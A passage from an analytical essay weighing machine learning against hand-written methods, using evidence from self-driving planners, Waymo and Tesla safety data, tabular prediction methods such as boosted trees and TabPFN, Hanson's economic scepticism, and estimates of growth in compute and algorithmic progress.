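The imitator is still well behind the hand-written planner from 2023, so the change from copying to practice seems to have mattered most. The margins at the top of nuPlan are tiny, since 0.4 points equals about four scenarios out of 1,118. InterPlan separates the planners better, but its official version has only 80 scenarios, and TerraZero had practised on similar scenes. TerraZero's developers wrote code to fill the training maps with traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers. They had to foresee these kinds of event, much as a rule-writer would,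 but they didn't have to write rules for handling them.

*RAD-LAD* (2026) points out that PDM-Closed also scores low on InterPlan partly because its route is fixed. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that considers more plans, scored over 20 points higher on InterPlan and less than one point lower on nuPlan. Hand-written planners had therefore not reached their limit in 2023.

Textbook planners can also cope with imperfect perception. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced only the planner in UniAD, a learned driving system, with each of 16 textbook methods. All of them relied on UniAD's error-prone perception, in a simulator with realistic camera images. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD, and hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 tests, compared with 31 for UniAD.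 UniAD learned its planning from human driving, so this is another case where imitation was outperformed. One newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same tests.

The self-play results are not yet easy to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a project whose goal is to use the approach on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The project's models do not match Gigaflow's performance.

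### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has gradually replaced separate programs with larger learned models. In Waymo (2024), its head of research still described a single foundation model for driving as an "opportunity". A foundation model is a large network that developers train broadly and then adapt to several jobs. A year later, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) presented such a model as the basis of the company's AI. One part of the model combines the sensor readings for quick reactions. A slower part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a technically clear lane. A third part predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car.

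Training adjusts the whole model together, but the model also outputs explicit lists of objects and road features that other software can check. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate system in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo calls this system "AI-based", so it is at least partly learned, but people wrote the laws and limits it enforces.

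Tesla has gone further in removing hand-written code. Version 12 of its driving software reached customers in early 2024. Tesla said in the release notes that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. The network relies mainly on cameras and does not use lidar. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in 2025 that many driving decisions are too hard to write down as rules. His example was a large puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. The decision depends on how bad the puddle is and how safe the other lane is, which vary from scene to scene. Tesla has published less than Waymo about any hand-written checks that remain.

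In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), a Waymo vice-president says that rivals' reliance on single networks is risky, because even the best models sometimes make things up and a car cannot undo a mistake. Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since a shortcut would reduce the value of its head start. Simulations by Le Large and colleagues provide some independent support for separate checks. In them, a shared hand-written check with stronger emergency braking cut the collisions the car caused from 25 to 16.

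In September 2026 Waymo published figures for 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. It reported 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The first figure represents 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 instead of about 1,025. These are the company's own calculations, though researchers have published peer-reviewed work on earlier data. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance and because catastrophic crashes are rare.

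The service is also large. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that it covered 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, although the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and offered its first rides without one in January 2026. Its safety reports cover cars with a person supervising, so they can't be compared with Waymo's figures. Even a fair comparison would not show whether hand-written checks are necessary, because Waymo also uses more kinds of sensors than Tesla and relies on detailed maps.

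### Why the service took so long

By 2010, Google's cars had completed ten 100-mile routes in California without the human driver taking over. In 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, and more than two years later it reported its first million driverless miles (Waymo 2023).

A successful demonstration is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a car crashes 100 times as often as the average American driver, or once every 8,290 km. Its chance of completing Google's 1,600 km without a crash is e^(−1,600/8,290), or 82%. For a car as safe as the average driver, the chance is 99.8%. The demonstration therefore favours the safe car over the dangerous one by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

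Even a million miles is not enough to show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars had two collisions of the kind people report to the police in their first million miles. With so few collisions, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 4 million miles to one in 140,000, a range that includes the American average of about one in 515,000. Deaths are even rarer, so comparing death rates takes more driving. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

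Rare events make a system hard to build as well as to test. Someone writing rules has to anticipate each event, and someone training a network has to find or create examples. Most recorded driving is routine, as Wu and colleagues note, so collecting more of it adds examples of rare events only slowly. Developers can create dangerous situations in a simulator, but the simulated traffic has to behave realistically.

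Progress is also slower because a single crash can end a driving company's business, whereas AlphaZero could lose millions of practice games without consequence. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, Waymo's main rival. The car hit her, misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, which made this case hard to foresee. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

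The delay is little evidence against learning as compared with hand-coding. For most of those years planners were written by hand, and nobody built a large driverless service with them either. But the delay is evidence against assuming that benchmark success will quickly lead to working systems, because cars handled ordinary cases well at least a decade before they handled rare ones acceptably. The same gap should appear in other work where errors are serious and hard to reverse, such as surgery. It should be much shorter where people can check a result before using it, as they can with a proof or a computer program.

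## Prediction problems in ordinary firms

A typical firm has far less data than a developer of self-driving cars. It has a modest table of customers, loans or machine parts, and wants to predict one column of it. On tables like these, simpler machine learning methods beat deep learning for years, and deep networks have moved ahead on the smaller tables only since about 2025. Firms also have to clean up their data and decide what to predict, and comparisons of prediction methods leave out that work.

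### Hanson's pipe comparison

Hanson's 2016 Overcoming Bias essay *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* compares two inventions. One makes every kind of pipe cheaper to build and maintain. The other costs so much per metre that it makes sense only for the very largest pipes. The second invention gets the dramatic demonstrations and press coverage, but if most of the value of pipes is in small ones, it will do much less for the economy than the first.

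Hanson argued that deep learning did best with plentiful data and needed scarce specialists, while most of the value of prediction came from simple methods and small data sets. He had posted a computer scientist's remark that most firms that think they want advanced machine learning just need "linear regression on cleaned-up data", and almost everyone who had seen such projects from the inside agreed. Linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A shop might forecast its weekly ice cream sales as 200 + 30 × the temperature + 50 × the number of advertisements, with the weights chosen to fit past sales as closely as possible.

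A better algorithm also leaves many of a firm's obstacles in place. The forecast may not be worth much, the department with the data may not want to share it, and acting on the forecast may require reorganising the firm. Hanson had heard that, where most of the value lay, most attempts to use the new methods did less good than the old methods would have. Managers were asking for deep learning because it was fashionable.

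Hanson concluded that the total effect would be limited. He was arguing against forecasts like Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of American employment was at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. He wrote that if a change that large had started, the new methods would be succeeding at an astonishing rate and creating huge revenues in many industries, and share prices would have risen much further. Even if self-driving cars displaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be an ordinary rate of automation by historical standards. Automation would have to displace workers in another ten jobs as big as driving over the same period for this time to be clearly different.

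Most of this evidence is hearsay. But firms seldom publish their failed projects, so gossip from people who worked on them may be more accurate than the published record.

### Many small tools

The essay is about the economy over two decades, and doesn't say how anyone will build general AI. Hanson supplied the missing premise in his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts. He said that in industry, education and competition between nations, most of the value of tools comes from many specific ones rather than the few most general ones. He sees a similar pattern in competition between living organisms, and expects intelligence to follow it too, with many partly general abilities and no single discovery that supplies most of them.

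Hanson thinks academics resist this idea because they are used to looking for a simple essence. They picture intelligence as whatever the mathematician John von Neumann had, and assume it must have consisted of about five things rather than 100,000. Hanson points out that citations in mathematics are no more concentrated on a few great papers than in other fields.

Hanson also draws on human evolution. He accepts the view that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in observing, imitating and speaking let people accumulate culture. But this example can be used against him, because if small changes to a shared design were enough, people owe most of their abilities to what they learn from each other, and a powerful way of learning mattered more than a large stock of built-in tools.

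The larger problem is that the premise doesn't address how a system could acquire what intelligence contains. General AI might need 100,000 tools and still get them all from one learning algorithm, much as GPT-2 learned some translation without anyone training it to translate. Hanson saw this possibility, but thought evolution had found many tools that no easy learning algorithm would find. Language models are evidence against this view, at least for abilities that show up in text.

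He said experiments could change his mind. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, put different amounts of work into each, and measure how much the architecture affects performance. If a better architecture improves performance by 10%, progress will come from accumulating small improvements. A hundredfold improvement would mean that one discovery could put its owner far ahead of everyone else.

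### Deciding what to predict

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to Sutton's choice of examples. In AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they argue that his bitter lesson holds for narrow tasks with clear right answers, such as winning at Go or naming the object in a photograph, but not for other tasks. As a counterexample, they cite a study of a car financing project in which a team of data scientists struggled even to define the target variable, the quantity their model was supposed to predict.

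For example, a lender might want a model that picks out good applicants. The model could predict who will repay, but the lender has repayment records only for people it accepted in the past, who may differ from other applicants. The model could instead predict who will take up a loan, but the applicants most likely to accept may be those other lenders have refused. The two targets give different models. The lender can't tell which to use from a high accuracy score on either one, so someone who knows the business has to decide.

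Narayanan and Kapoor concede that deep learning is quite general compared with earlier methods, that its researchers have proved sceptics wrong before, and that expert knowledge has often turned out less useful than people expected. One reader objected that language as a whole is not bounded in the way chess is, and language models have since strengthened that objection. But the lender can't train a model on people's preferences, as developers of language models do, because nobody can tell from two application forms which applicant will repay.

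Preparing the data and connecting the model to the rest of the business also takes a lot of ordinary software. In 2015 David Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which gets data into and out of general-purpose learning packages. The 5% figure understates how much of the system's behaviour comes from learning, because it counts only code, and a short training program can produce millions of learned weights. But people had to write and maintain the glue code, and a better learning algorithm would have saved them little of that work.

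### Boosted trees against neural networks

After a firm has chosen a target and cleaned its table, the methods can compete on equal terms. For years the usual winner was gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, such as "Is the invoice over £5,000?", that ends in a prediction. Boosting adds many small trees together:

1. Give every row the same starting prediction, such as the average.
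2. Work out how wrong the prediction is for each row.
3. Build a small tree that predicts these errors.
4. Add a fraction of the tree's output to the predictions, and go back to step 2.

The prediction for row *x* after *m* trees is *F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + *η* · *h*ₘ(*x*), where *h*ₘ is the newest tree and *η* is the fraction of its output added to the previous prediction.

Suppose a firm's customers pay 10 days late on average, so the model's first prediction for every invoice is 10 days. For an invoice paid 30 days late, the error is 20. The first tree groups this invoice with others over £5,000, which have an average error of 12. If *η* is 0.1, the prediction rises by 1.2 to 11.2 days, and the next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, including 18.8 for this invoice. Hundreds of small corrections can capture complicated patterns, and keeping them small makes the model less likely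 to fit noise in the data.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree-based methods, including the popular program XGBoost, with four neural networks on 45 tables. In the main tests, they trained on no more than 10,000 rows of each table. The tree-based methods performed better, however many combinations of settings the researchers tried, and also ran faster. Poor tuning could not explain the result, because the researchers tried about 400 combinations for each method on each table.

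The researchers then altered the tables to find out why. One reason was that real tables contain abrupt jumps, like a delivery charge that disappears above £50. A tree can reproduce a jump with one question, but networks tend to learn smooth curves. When the researchers smoothed the answers in the training data, the trees became much less accurate and the networks barely changed.

Useless columns were another problem for networks. A boosted tree can ignore them, and it lost little accuracy when the researchers removed up to half of the columns, starting with the least important. Removing these columns narrowed the accuracy gap between trees and the simpler networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

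Networks also made poor use of the fact that each column usually means something by itself, such as a person's age or weight. A tree tests one column at a time, while a standard network mixes the columns from the start. When the researchers removed the trees' advantage by replacing the columns with random blends of them, the networks beat the trees.

Boosted trees and linear regression are both machine learning, because an algorithm chooses the questions in the trees and the weights in the regression by fitting them to data. The trees' success therefore doesn't support hand-coding. Deep networks did worse than a simpler method on an important kind of problem, which is evidence against the narrow conclusion about today's methods but not against the wide conclusion about learning in general.

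They also don't test Hanson's remark about linear regression. Grinsztajn and colleagues left out any table on which linear regression (or logistic regression, for yes-or-no questions) came within 5% of both a boosted tree and a neural network. They also removed missing values and excluded data that change over time. Someone had already done the cleaning that Hanson considers more important than the choice of method before the methods were compared.

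Predicting people's lives is a better test. In a study published in 2020, 160 teams received thousands of facts about each of several thousand families and tried to predict six outcomes, including the children's school grades. The best entries predicted only slightly better than a regression with four inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor mention results like this as evidence that deep learning is not good at everything.

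But a near-tie may only show there was little left to predict. If most of what happens to a family depends on events nobody recorded, no method can do much better than a simple one. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded tables where regression did well because close scores suggest that both methods are near the best achievable result. Ties like this would happen whether or not deep learning leads to general AI, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

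### TabPFN and other pretrained models

The networks in the 2022 comparison started from nothing on each new table. TabPFN, a transformer developed by Prior Labs, learns beforehand how to make predictions from tables in general. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that its developers train it only on artificial tables:

1. A program invents a random system of causes and effects. For example, column C might be twice column A minus column B, plus some noise, and column D might jump whenever C passes 5.
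2. The program generates a table from this system and hides some of the entries in one column.
3. The network predicts the hidden entries from the rest of the table, and training adjusts it to reduce its errors.
4. This repeats with a new system each time. The first version trained on millions of tables, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).
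5. A user supplies a real table, including the rows to predict. The network reads it and fills in the gaps, with no further training.

The network learns to approximate a calculation that would take far too long to do exactly. For each possible system *s*, the calculation multiplies the probability of an answer under *s* by the probability of *s* given the rows the user has supplied, and then adds up the results:

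P(answer | table) = Σₛ P(answer | *s*) × P(*s* | table)

Systems that explain the known rows well therefore influence the prediction most. People still contribute knowledge when they design the program that invents the systems, because that program has to produce tables that resemble real ones.

In 2025 TabPFN's developers reported that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, version 2 did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods that they had tuned for four hours. Their later paper, *TabPFN-3* (2026), says that pretrained networks have since displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks. The maximum table size has grown from 1,000 rows in the first version to 50,000 in version 2.5 and a million in version 3, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). Version 3.5 came out in September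 2026, and its report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), refers to competing models from Google and others.

Results outside the developers' own reports are less one-sided. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes these scores on medical tables, where higher is better:

| Data set | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 ± 0.022 | 0.842 ± 0.028 |
| Heart | 0.885 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.029 |
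| Breast cancer | 0.988 ± 0.008 | 0.995 ± 0.005 |
| SUPPORT2 | 0.981 ± 0.001 | 0.979 ± 0.001 |
| MIMIC | 0.819 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.010 |
| eICU | 0.792 ± 0.002 | 0.759 ± 0.005 |

On two further tables the methods were within 0.001 of each other. TabPFN-3's leads are all small compared with the margins of variation, while XGBoost's leads on MIMIC and eICU are well outside them. Both data sets come from intensive care records, which resemble an ordinary organisation's data more than a tidy research table does. So it is too early to say that deep learning is the best method for tabular data.

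TabPFN undermines part of the pipe argument. In 2016 deep learning suited only large problems because each one needed its own data, training and specialists. TabPFN is pretrained, so its developer pays for the training once and every user benefits. It started with the smallest tables, and it predicts in a fraction of the time it takes to tune and train XGBoost. In Hanson's terms, the expensive invention now fits small pipes. It is harder to establish how many firms use TabPFN. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists dozens of applications, including one at the drug company GSK, but many are medical research projects rather than routine business.

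The lead that tree-based models held in 2022 should therefore have counted for little as evidence against deep learning, like the defeat of learning methods at chess in 1997. But closing the gap took more than extra compute, because researchers first had to think of training a network on synthetic tables. Anyone who expected the networks of 2022 to win simply by getting larger would have predicted the right winner but missed the need for a new training method.

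### Does value to firms say anything about general AI?

There is a good case that a technique's success on firms' prediction problems is evidence about whether it will lead to general AI. General AI has to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and people do much of that work for firms and other organisations. Nobody chose a firm's problems for being easy to score, and a firm loses money if it picks the wrong method. Even benchmarks that imitate office work may be a poor substitute. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to write. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that building such benchmarks is a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

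Whether firms adopt a technique may also directly affect its progress toward general AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers can create general AI in the lab alone. If a system can learn some skills only by doing real work, a technique that firms are slow to adopt will also be slow to improve.

However, a firm chooses a technique for its value after costs, not for its ability alone. Suppose perfect use of a data set would be worth £50,000 a year. A regression that costs £1,000 and captures 90% of this value is worth £44,000 after costs. A neural network that costs £20,000 and captures 98% is worth £29,000. The firm should choose the regression, although the network is better at the task. It would make the same choice whether or not neural networks were the route to general AI.

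Predicting the values in a column is also a small part of the intellectual work in these projects. The analyst does most of it by deciding what to predict, noticing that half the dates are wrong and persuading the sales department to share its records. A general AI would have to replace the analyst. A language model working as an agent can attempt that, but linear regression and boosted trees cannot. If Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that choosing the problem and preparing the data are the hard parts, then the success of simple methods at prediction, the easy part, is weak evidence about which techniques will lead to general AI.

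One would also expect a technology with very wide uses to have small economic effects early on. In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) describe machine learning as such a technology, which can take years or even decades to produce much value because firms have to reorganise around it. They had online workers rate 2,069 work activities on 23 statements about how well machine learning could do them, using a scale from 1 to 5. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. The averages for whole occupations were mostly close together, with massage therapists lowest at 2.78 and concierges among the highest at 3.9.

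On this account, machine learning has uses in nearly every kind of work, at large and small scales, but a firm has to redesign its jobs before it can benefit. That would explain the disappointing projects Hanson heard about even if deep learning has broad uses. However, the ratings covered only technical feasibility, and the online workers may not have known much about machine learning or the jobs.

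### Hanson's forecasts ten years later

Hanson wrote in 2016 that if the boom rested on such grand hopes, it "must soon bust", but it has since grown far larger. One of his tests was share prices. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) reports that the value of seven companies closely linked to generative AI rose by $16 trillion in three years, to a third of the value of all listed American companies. Investors may be wrong, as the article's title suggests. But Hanson had offered the lack of such a rise as evidence that no great change was coming, so the rise must be at least some evidence that one is.

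His scepticism about jobs has held up much better. Thirteen years after Frey and Osborne's estimate, computers have taken over nowhere near 47% of American jobs, and driverless taxis have displaced only a small share of drivers. The economist Luis Garicano expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but in Persuasion's 2026 interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he sees no large fall so far in work for translators, customer service agents or programmers, the three groups he thought most exposed. He expects slow steps to hold back growth. For example, a drug that AI finds in days still needs years of clinical trials.

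Other writers still argue that AI will have limited impact. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI will mainly help manufacturing and professions such as law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies. It says doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. But that is a large gain, equal to about nine years of growth at the present American rate of 2%. The calculation also assumes that AI will do little for the other 80% of the economy, which is the point in dispute.

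Hanson gave a later forecast in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150 and said he would bet against its arrival within 30 years. He recalled leaving graduate school in 1983 because impressive demonstrations had persuaded him that such AI was near, and said similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He recommended watching how much the world pays for AI's contributions compared with those of human workers, a share he said was very low and rising very slowly.

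The share is still low, but it is now rising quickly. In December 2025 the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $30.5 billion, roughly five to seven times as much as a year earlier but still under 0.03% of world output. If revenue grew fivefold each year, it would take about four more years to pass 10% of world output. At 50% a year, it would take about 15. Nobody knows which rate is more realistic. If growth is fast, Hanson's measure gives little warning, because the share looks negligible until the last few years.

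Hanson also thought a brain emulation, a computer model that copies the workings of a human brain, was a bit more likely than a language model to reach human level first. An emulation's abilities would come from evolution and from the life of the person whose brain it copied, which makes it an alternative to both hand-coding and machine learning. Nobody has built one, so there are no benchmark or business results for comparing it with either technique.

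## How long machine learning has had enough computing power and know-how

Hand-written planners were beating learned ones at driving in 2023, and boosted trees were beating neural networks on tabular data in 2022. Both results looked out of date within about three years. Defenders of machine learning use reversals like these to argue that a method that has had enough compute and know-how for only a few years can't fairly be judged by the tasks it has not yet taken over. If that is right, a loss like the one at NetHack should barely count against the extrapolation argument. But the defense depends heavily on when the "few years" began and whether compute will keep growing.

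### Possible starting dates

The earliest plausible date is 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation. This procedure calculates how much a small change in the strength of each connection in a network would raise or lower the error. Developers still train language models this way, so on this criterion machine learning has had 40 years.

Reading handwritten zip codes was an early industrial use of machine learning. In 1989 the US Postal Service gave Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs 9,298 scans of them. According to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, the team trained a network on 7,291 of the scans, it read 95% of the rest correctly, and the system came into wide use in the early 1990s. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reports a 1%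 error rate when the network could reject about 9% of the images, and says the team designed the network's architecture specifically for the task.

Most histories of deep learning would start the record in 2012 instead, when AlexNet showed what cheap graphics processors could do. Someone who cares mainly about generality might choose 2020, when GPT-3 could attempt many tasks that nobody had trained it for. One could even argue for late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributes it to reasoning models. The record is therefore 40, 14, six or two years long, depending on the starting date.

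The compute figures show how different these periods were. The last three rows are Epoch AI's estimates. The first row is a rough calculation for the 1989 network, using its 64,660 connections, six operations per connection for each image, and 23 passes through the data.

| System | Year | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zip code network | 1989 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
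| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. Epoch AI estimates that it has since grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year for notable models. Over 14 years, compute would grow by a factor of about 340 at the old rate and nearly 400 million at the new one.

The date when machine learning first had enough compute depends on the task. Seventy billion operations were enough to read zip codes in 1989 but would have been far too few for Go.

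### Old problems with new methods, and the reverse

Computing power and know-how grew together, so it is hard to tell which of them earlier machine learning lacked. One way to find out is to repeat an old experiment and change only one of the two.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, did this in 2022 with LeCun's digit network. The original scans were no longer available, so he used a similar set of digits, shrunk to the same size. According to the online demonstration *LeCun 1989 CNN*, the 1989 network got 5.0% of its test images wrong and Karpathy's faithful copy got 4.09% wrong. He then kept the small network and data set but trained with methods invented later, including a better way of choosing the size of each adjustment, shifting the training images slightly to create new ones, and randomly switching off parts of the network. According to *深度神经网络*, a bilingual summary of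 his post, these methods cut the error rate by 60%, to about 1.6%, and training ran about 3,000 times faster than in 1989.

The original version took three days to train on a 1989 workstation. The improved version made more passes through the data, but it would still have needed weeks at most on the same machine. So for this task, LeCun's team had enough hardware to do much better but lacked the know-how. However, people found the better methods by running a great many experiments, which would have been slow at three days each.

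In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants race to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy on the same hardware, eight graphics processors. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes about a year later. Because the hardware was fixed, none of this speedup came from better chips, though some came from using the chips more fully rather than from better learning.

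In a similar comparison for chess, hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated in 2020 that Stockfish 8 would have reached Deep Blue's level on a desktop processor from 1994. Better programming was worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. But people wrote Stockfish 8's evaluation function by hand, so this know-how belonged to hand-coded AI. People have therefore judged hand-coded AI, as well as machine learning, before its techniques were mature.

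In rough notes on Sutton's essay, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have trounced a program using AlphaZero's approach on the computers of 1997. He says he has no actual evidence for this, but some arithmetic supports his guess. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the training took 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. The fastest computer in the world in 1997 managed about 10¹² a second, so it would have needed 210 years, or 21 if AlphaZero's chips were running at only a tenth of their peak. Deep Blue was weaker than Stockfish, so overtaking it would have taken somewhat less time, but still too long to be practical.

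People did try learned evaluation in the 1990s. Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess only occasionally beat an ordinary chess program. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself, came close to the best human players in 1992. So the idea worked on a game that needed little compute and failed on one that needed more, as we would expect if the reply is right.

Nielsen's more general complaint is that Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective, and "ultimately" could mean in five years or in a hundred. A believer in the bitter lesson in 1997 would have been right about chess in the long run but would still have lost that year's match.

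### Know-how that pays off only at scale

Researchers have tried to measure directly how much know-how has contributed to language models. They usually express this as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if a new method needs a tenth of the compute an old one did to get the same result. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere used hundreds of published models to estimate that the gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000, or a factor of 2.8 a year. If that is right, know-how mattered a great deal by itself.

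Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at first could not account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, and together they reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the standard network for language before the transformer. Including other researchers' estimates for changes that Gundlach's team had not tested still left the total under 100.

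They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale: it was 7.9 at a modest level of accuracy and 29 at a higher one. Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gave this breakdown:

- The change from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352.
- A better division of compute between a larger network and more training text was worth 3.7.
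- Everything else was worth about 2.6.

Together these account for a factor of about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Only the first two depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically.

The curves extrapolate a long way, to 1.3 × 10²² operations, from experiments in which the largest network had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. Other estimates of the yearly gain are no more certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of between 4 and 8 times a year, depending on the method, with margins of error that run from 1 to 10, and had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale.

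If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, the reply is much better supported. Someone who had thought of the transformer in 1997 would have seen little or no improvement on the computers of the day, and might well have dropped it. Researchers could not have gained this kind of know-how much before they had the compute. The years when they understood backpropagation but had little compute should therefore count for little when judging what machine learning can do with today's computers.

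### A task that needs a thousand times more compute

Suppose machine learning could do some task with 1,000 times today's compute, and compute grows fourfold a year. In about five years, machine learning will be able to do the task, since 4⁵ = 1,024. In the fourth year it will still not have done it, but that fact will be almost useless for predicting whether it soon will.

The date depends heavily on the growth rate. If better methods also make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, the combined growth is twelvefold a year and the wait is under three years. If spending stops rising and only chips improve, the wait is 20 years, assuming the 32-fold improvement per decade that Gundlach and colleagues use for Moore's law.

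Usually nobody knows that the factor is 1,000. Suppose instead that, if learning can do the task at all, the extra compute could be anything from one to a trillion times today's, with each factor of ten equally likely. Compute again grows fourfold a year. If learning can't do the task, it is certain to go on failing, so the likelihood ratio is easy to work out:

| Further years of failure | Chance of this if learning can do the task | Failure divides the odds that it can by |
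|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 2 |
| 15 | 25% | 4 |

Failure is therefore weak evidence at first, but it becomes fairly strong evidence if it continues for a long time while compute keeps growing. If compute stops growing, further failures add almost no evidence, because nobody would expect success under either hypothesis.

### How the reply can go wrong

The table also shows how defenders could abuse the argument. If they widen the possible range from 12 factors of ten to 30, ten years of failure divide the odds by only 1.25. A defender who widens the range after each disappointment can explain away any result. The argument is useful only if its defenders say beforehand which tasks machine learning will solve and roughly when.

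Machine learning researchers have sometimes made the right kind of forecast, one that could turn out to be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. It was a bad forecast, as hospitals still relied on radiologists in 2021.

For some tasks, waiting won't help. Nielsen notes that nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator. Hand-coded arithmetic is already exact and uses almost no compute, so a network with unlimited compute could at best match it. More compute also can't supply information missing from the data, which may be the problem with robot hands.

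Machine learning's short record limits the evidence for it as well as the evidence against it. If its defeats before 2012 don't count because the method was immature, the evidence for it has to come from the 14 years since. The wins in those years shared a cause, cheaper compute, and they came early because they were on the tasks that needed the least compute. They are therefore weak evidence about tasks that need a million times more. Anyone who excuses machine learning's failure at NetHack by citing a shortage of compute should also give less weight to its success at Go.

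Hanson doubts that anything has changed. In the mid-2010s a newspaper columnist argued that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data had made AI different. Hanson replied in *This Time Isn't Different* that all three had been true of most earlier booms. He added that people had expected every few decades for centuries that machines would soon put everyone out of work, but jobs had disappeared at a slow, steady rate throughout.

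Hanson's explanation is close to the worked example. Suppose the ability a machine needs to replace a worker varies between jobs by many factors of ten, with jobs spread fairly evenly across those factors of ten. Steady exponential progress would then displace a small, roughly constant share of workers each year. If ability grew fourfold a year, machines would take over about 5% of jobs a year with a range of 12 factors of ten, and 2% with a range of 30. Hanson and the defenders of learning can therefore agree about why machines cannot yet do a given task. They disagree about how wide the range is, and only the rate at which machines take over tasks can settle that.

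He was right that cheaper hardware was nothing new, but training compute began to grow faster than in any earlier boom. It went from doubling every 20 months to doubling about every six, chiefly because companies spent far more on it. This growth has to end, since spending on training can't outpace the economy forever.

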